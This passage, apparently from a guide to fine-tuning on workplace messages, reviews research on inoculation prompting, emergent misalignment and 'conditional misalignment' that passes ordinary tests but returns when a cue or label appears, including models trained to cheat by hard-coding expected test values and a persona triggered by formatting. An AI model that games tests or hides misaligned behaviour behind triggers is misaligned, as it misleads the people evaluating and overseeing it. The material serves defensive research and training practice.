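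One fine-tuning experiment gives some direct evidence that a label can keep two habits separate. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time. They repeated the training with the system message "You always speak in Spanish" on the Spanish examples and no message on the French ones. The resulting model reliably answered in French when tested without the message.

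That experiment also suggests that developers should leave the label off the replies they want in ordinary use and put it on the rest, because the unlabelled examples set the default. Labelling adds only a few tokens per example, but it requires knowing where each example came from, and people often lose that information when they merge datasets.

### Asking for the unwanted habit

The Spanish message describes a behaviour instead of naming a source, so it is an example of inoculation prompting. The developer writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted habit, adds it to the training prompts, leaves the replies unchanged and trains as usual. The deployed model runs without the instruction.

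Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction asking for the unwanted habit during training, works by making that habit less surprising. Suppose the model gives "tomorrow" a probability of 0.05 after an ordinary request, but 0.90 after an instruction to put off all work. Training pushes the model towards "tomorrow" in proportion to one minus that probability, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.10. The push towards the rest of the reply stays the same, so the model can still learn the tone or the facts.

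In one test, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, GPT-4.1 later answered new questions in English and often still used capitals. The method can therefore separate two habits that appear together in every example, which deleting examples can't do. The separation wasn't perfect, because the instruction also weakened GPT-4.1's habit of using capitals.

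In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on code. They trained Qwen 2 7B only on solutions that cheated by returning the one value a visible test expected. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than the starting model. It had presumably learned to write Python and follow requests without learning to cheat by default.

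The wording of the instruction matters a great deal. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Wichers and colleagues recommend trying several instructions on the starting model and choosing the one that brings out the most unwanted behaviour. In four settings, the amount of unwanted behaviour an instruction brought out correlated with its later success at 0.57 to 0.90. The rule failed for the raw Qwen model, which didn't follow any of the instructions.

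An instruction has to name the habit it is meant to prevent. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by insecure code by training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", but the models still wrote insecure code when the instruction was removed. For an office archive, a general instruction such as "You are a careless employee" might therefore still let the model learn to put tasks off. "You put off every task and promise it for tomorrow" is a better candidate, though nobody has reported trying it.

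The method requires one extra sentence per example and a few short tests. It seems fairly safe on data that doesn't show the unwanted habit. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss in task performance, but a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

### Habits that return on cue

A model that learns a habit only in the presence of an instruction may show it again whenever something similar to that instruction appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this after inoculation prompting, after dilution with good data and after later training on good data.

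In one experiment, the researchers mixed 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting, with 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked its name in that format, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Tested without the prompt, seven of them said they were Hitler at most 1% of the time, but with the prompt the rate was close to 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers.

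An office model's standing instruction, such as "Never promise work for tomorrow", could therefore cause the behaviour it forbids if the developer had used similar words for inoculation. A second inoculation prompt had a much narrower effect, so the risk varies with the prompt.

Diluting insecure code with helpful chat can hide misalignment in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of the two. On ordinary questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system message asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

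Training on good data afterwards worked better. After 10,000 helpful replies, the rate with the coding message was 0.41%, compared with zero for the untrained GPT-4o. The difference is small, but it shows why Epifano's 2.4% after extra training needs a second test with medical cues.

The same study helps to explain the teaching control, in which asking for insecure code to use in a class seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on that data behaved well on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. The teaching request had partly confined the misalignment to similar requests. GPT-4o showed almost none of this effect, giving misaligned answers to such questions 0.3% of the time.

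Training on the model's own replies reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. With that prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training replies, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

### When clean data makes bad data stronger

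Adding good data can hide a trait, but Clarke and colleagues found that it can also create one that the bad data alone did not teach. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 number lists for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a copy trained on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and never answered other users in German.

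The clean data led the model to associate the trait with Michael's name. Every example in the first dataset was a number task that mentioned Michael, so the trait could have gone with either the task or the name. The clean lists had the task without the trait, which left the name as the explanation. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Training for longer on the original 5,000 lists didn't produce the effect.

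They describe this with a simple regression model. The fraction of the trait that the model shows when the cue is present is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean task matches the bad one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively, during training. With illustrative values of $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, 5,000 bad examples alone give $L=0.03$. Adding 5,000 closely matched clean examples raises $L$ to 0.63, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data, with $q=0$, leaves it at 0.03.

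The effect also occurs without hidden signals in number lists. Adding 20,000 modern names to the old bird names raised Qwen's 19th-century answers to Michael from 8.1% to 71.9%. In a test that combined cheating examples with an inoculation prompt, adding clean examples raised misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%, but the rate under a normal prompt stayed close to the untrained model's. These tests used small models and deliberately constructed datasets, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown.

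Epifano found that more good answers reduce misalignment, but tested this with general questions that contained no special cue. Clarke and colleagues found the increase only when the cue was present, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The content of the good data may also matter. A corrected medical answer shows good advice in the setting where the bad advice appeared, which weakens the link between that setting and bad advice. Clean lists for Alice strengthen the link between Michael and German because they leave Michael's examples unchanged.

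By the same reasoning, a source label that appears only on Tom's messages could become a reliable trigger for his deferrals. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such labels before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this. A developer who wants to keep styles apart would do the opposite. Labels make sense if the developer can keep them out of the prompt, but they are riskier if users can type anything that resembles one.

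### What screening can miss

These results show a limit to what a developer can learn by checking data before training. Someone who trained a trial model on the 5,000 number lists alone would conclude that they were harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) also found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

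Checking a model's internal features may give an earlier warning of misalignment than testing its answers. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in their training data, the toxic persona feature became active at 5%, a level at which the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. This method helps only with traits whose features the developer already knows.

Developers can also choose the good data to prevent a particular side effect. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) mixes ordinary examples into harmful data, in shares from 1% to 50%. It also proposes choosing examples by how differently two language models predict them, to find replies that a model with a bad persona would predict poorly. Mixing in replies written by another model tended to make the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent, which is another reason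 to prefer replies written by the starting model.

### A procedure for using workplace messages

A team that wants a model to learn from its own message archive could work in this order:

1. Read a random sample of a few hundred replies and count how many defer, ask, redirect and deliver. This works well, but only for visible habits.
2. List the tools, files and reminders the deployed model will have. Rewrite each deferral as finished work if the model could have done it, and otherwise as a reply that says what is missing. Epifano's results support rewriting over deletion for harmful advice, but nobody has tested it on promises.
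3. Delete duplicates and exchanges that no one can repair. There is little evidence that deleting some of the bad replies changes a habit much.
4. Write some of the good replies in the same casual format as the archive, with the same names and system message. Otherwise those features will appear only with the deferrals that the filter missed. This follows from Clarke and colleagues' explanation, but they didn't test it as a remedy.
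5. Train a trial copy on the exact mixture planned for the final model, and a second on the untouched archive for comparison. The evidence for testing the whole mixture is strong, because the same examples had almost no effect alone and a large one in a mixture.
6. Send both copies and the starting model the same requests, half of which the model can carry out. Write each request in plain English and in office shorthand, and run it with and without the training system message and any source labels. Dubiński and colleagues' results make this the best-supported step, since several of their models passed the ordinary test and failed when a cue was present.
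7. If the trial copy still defers too often, train it briefly on more corrected replies, or train again with an inoculation prompt that names the habit. Both have worked on other traits. Then repeat the tests, adding requests that contain the inoculation prompt, a paraphrase of it and its opposite.
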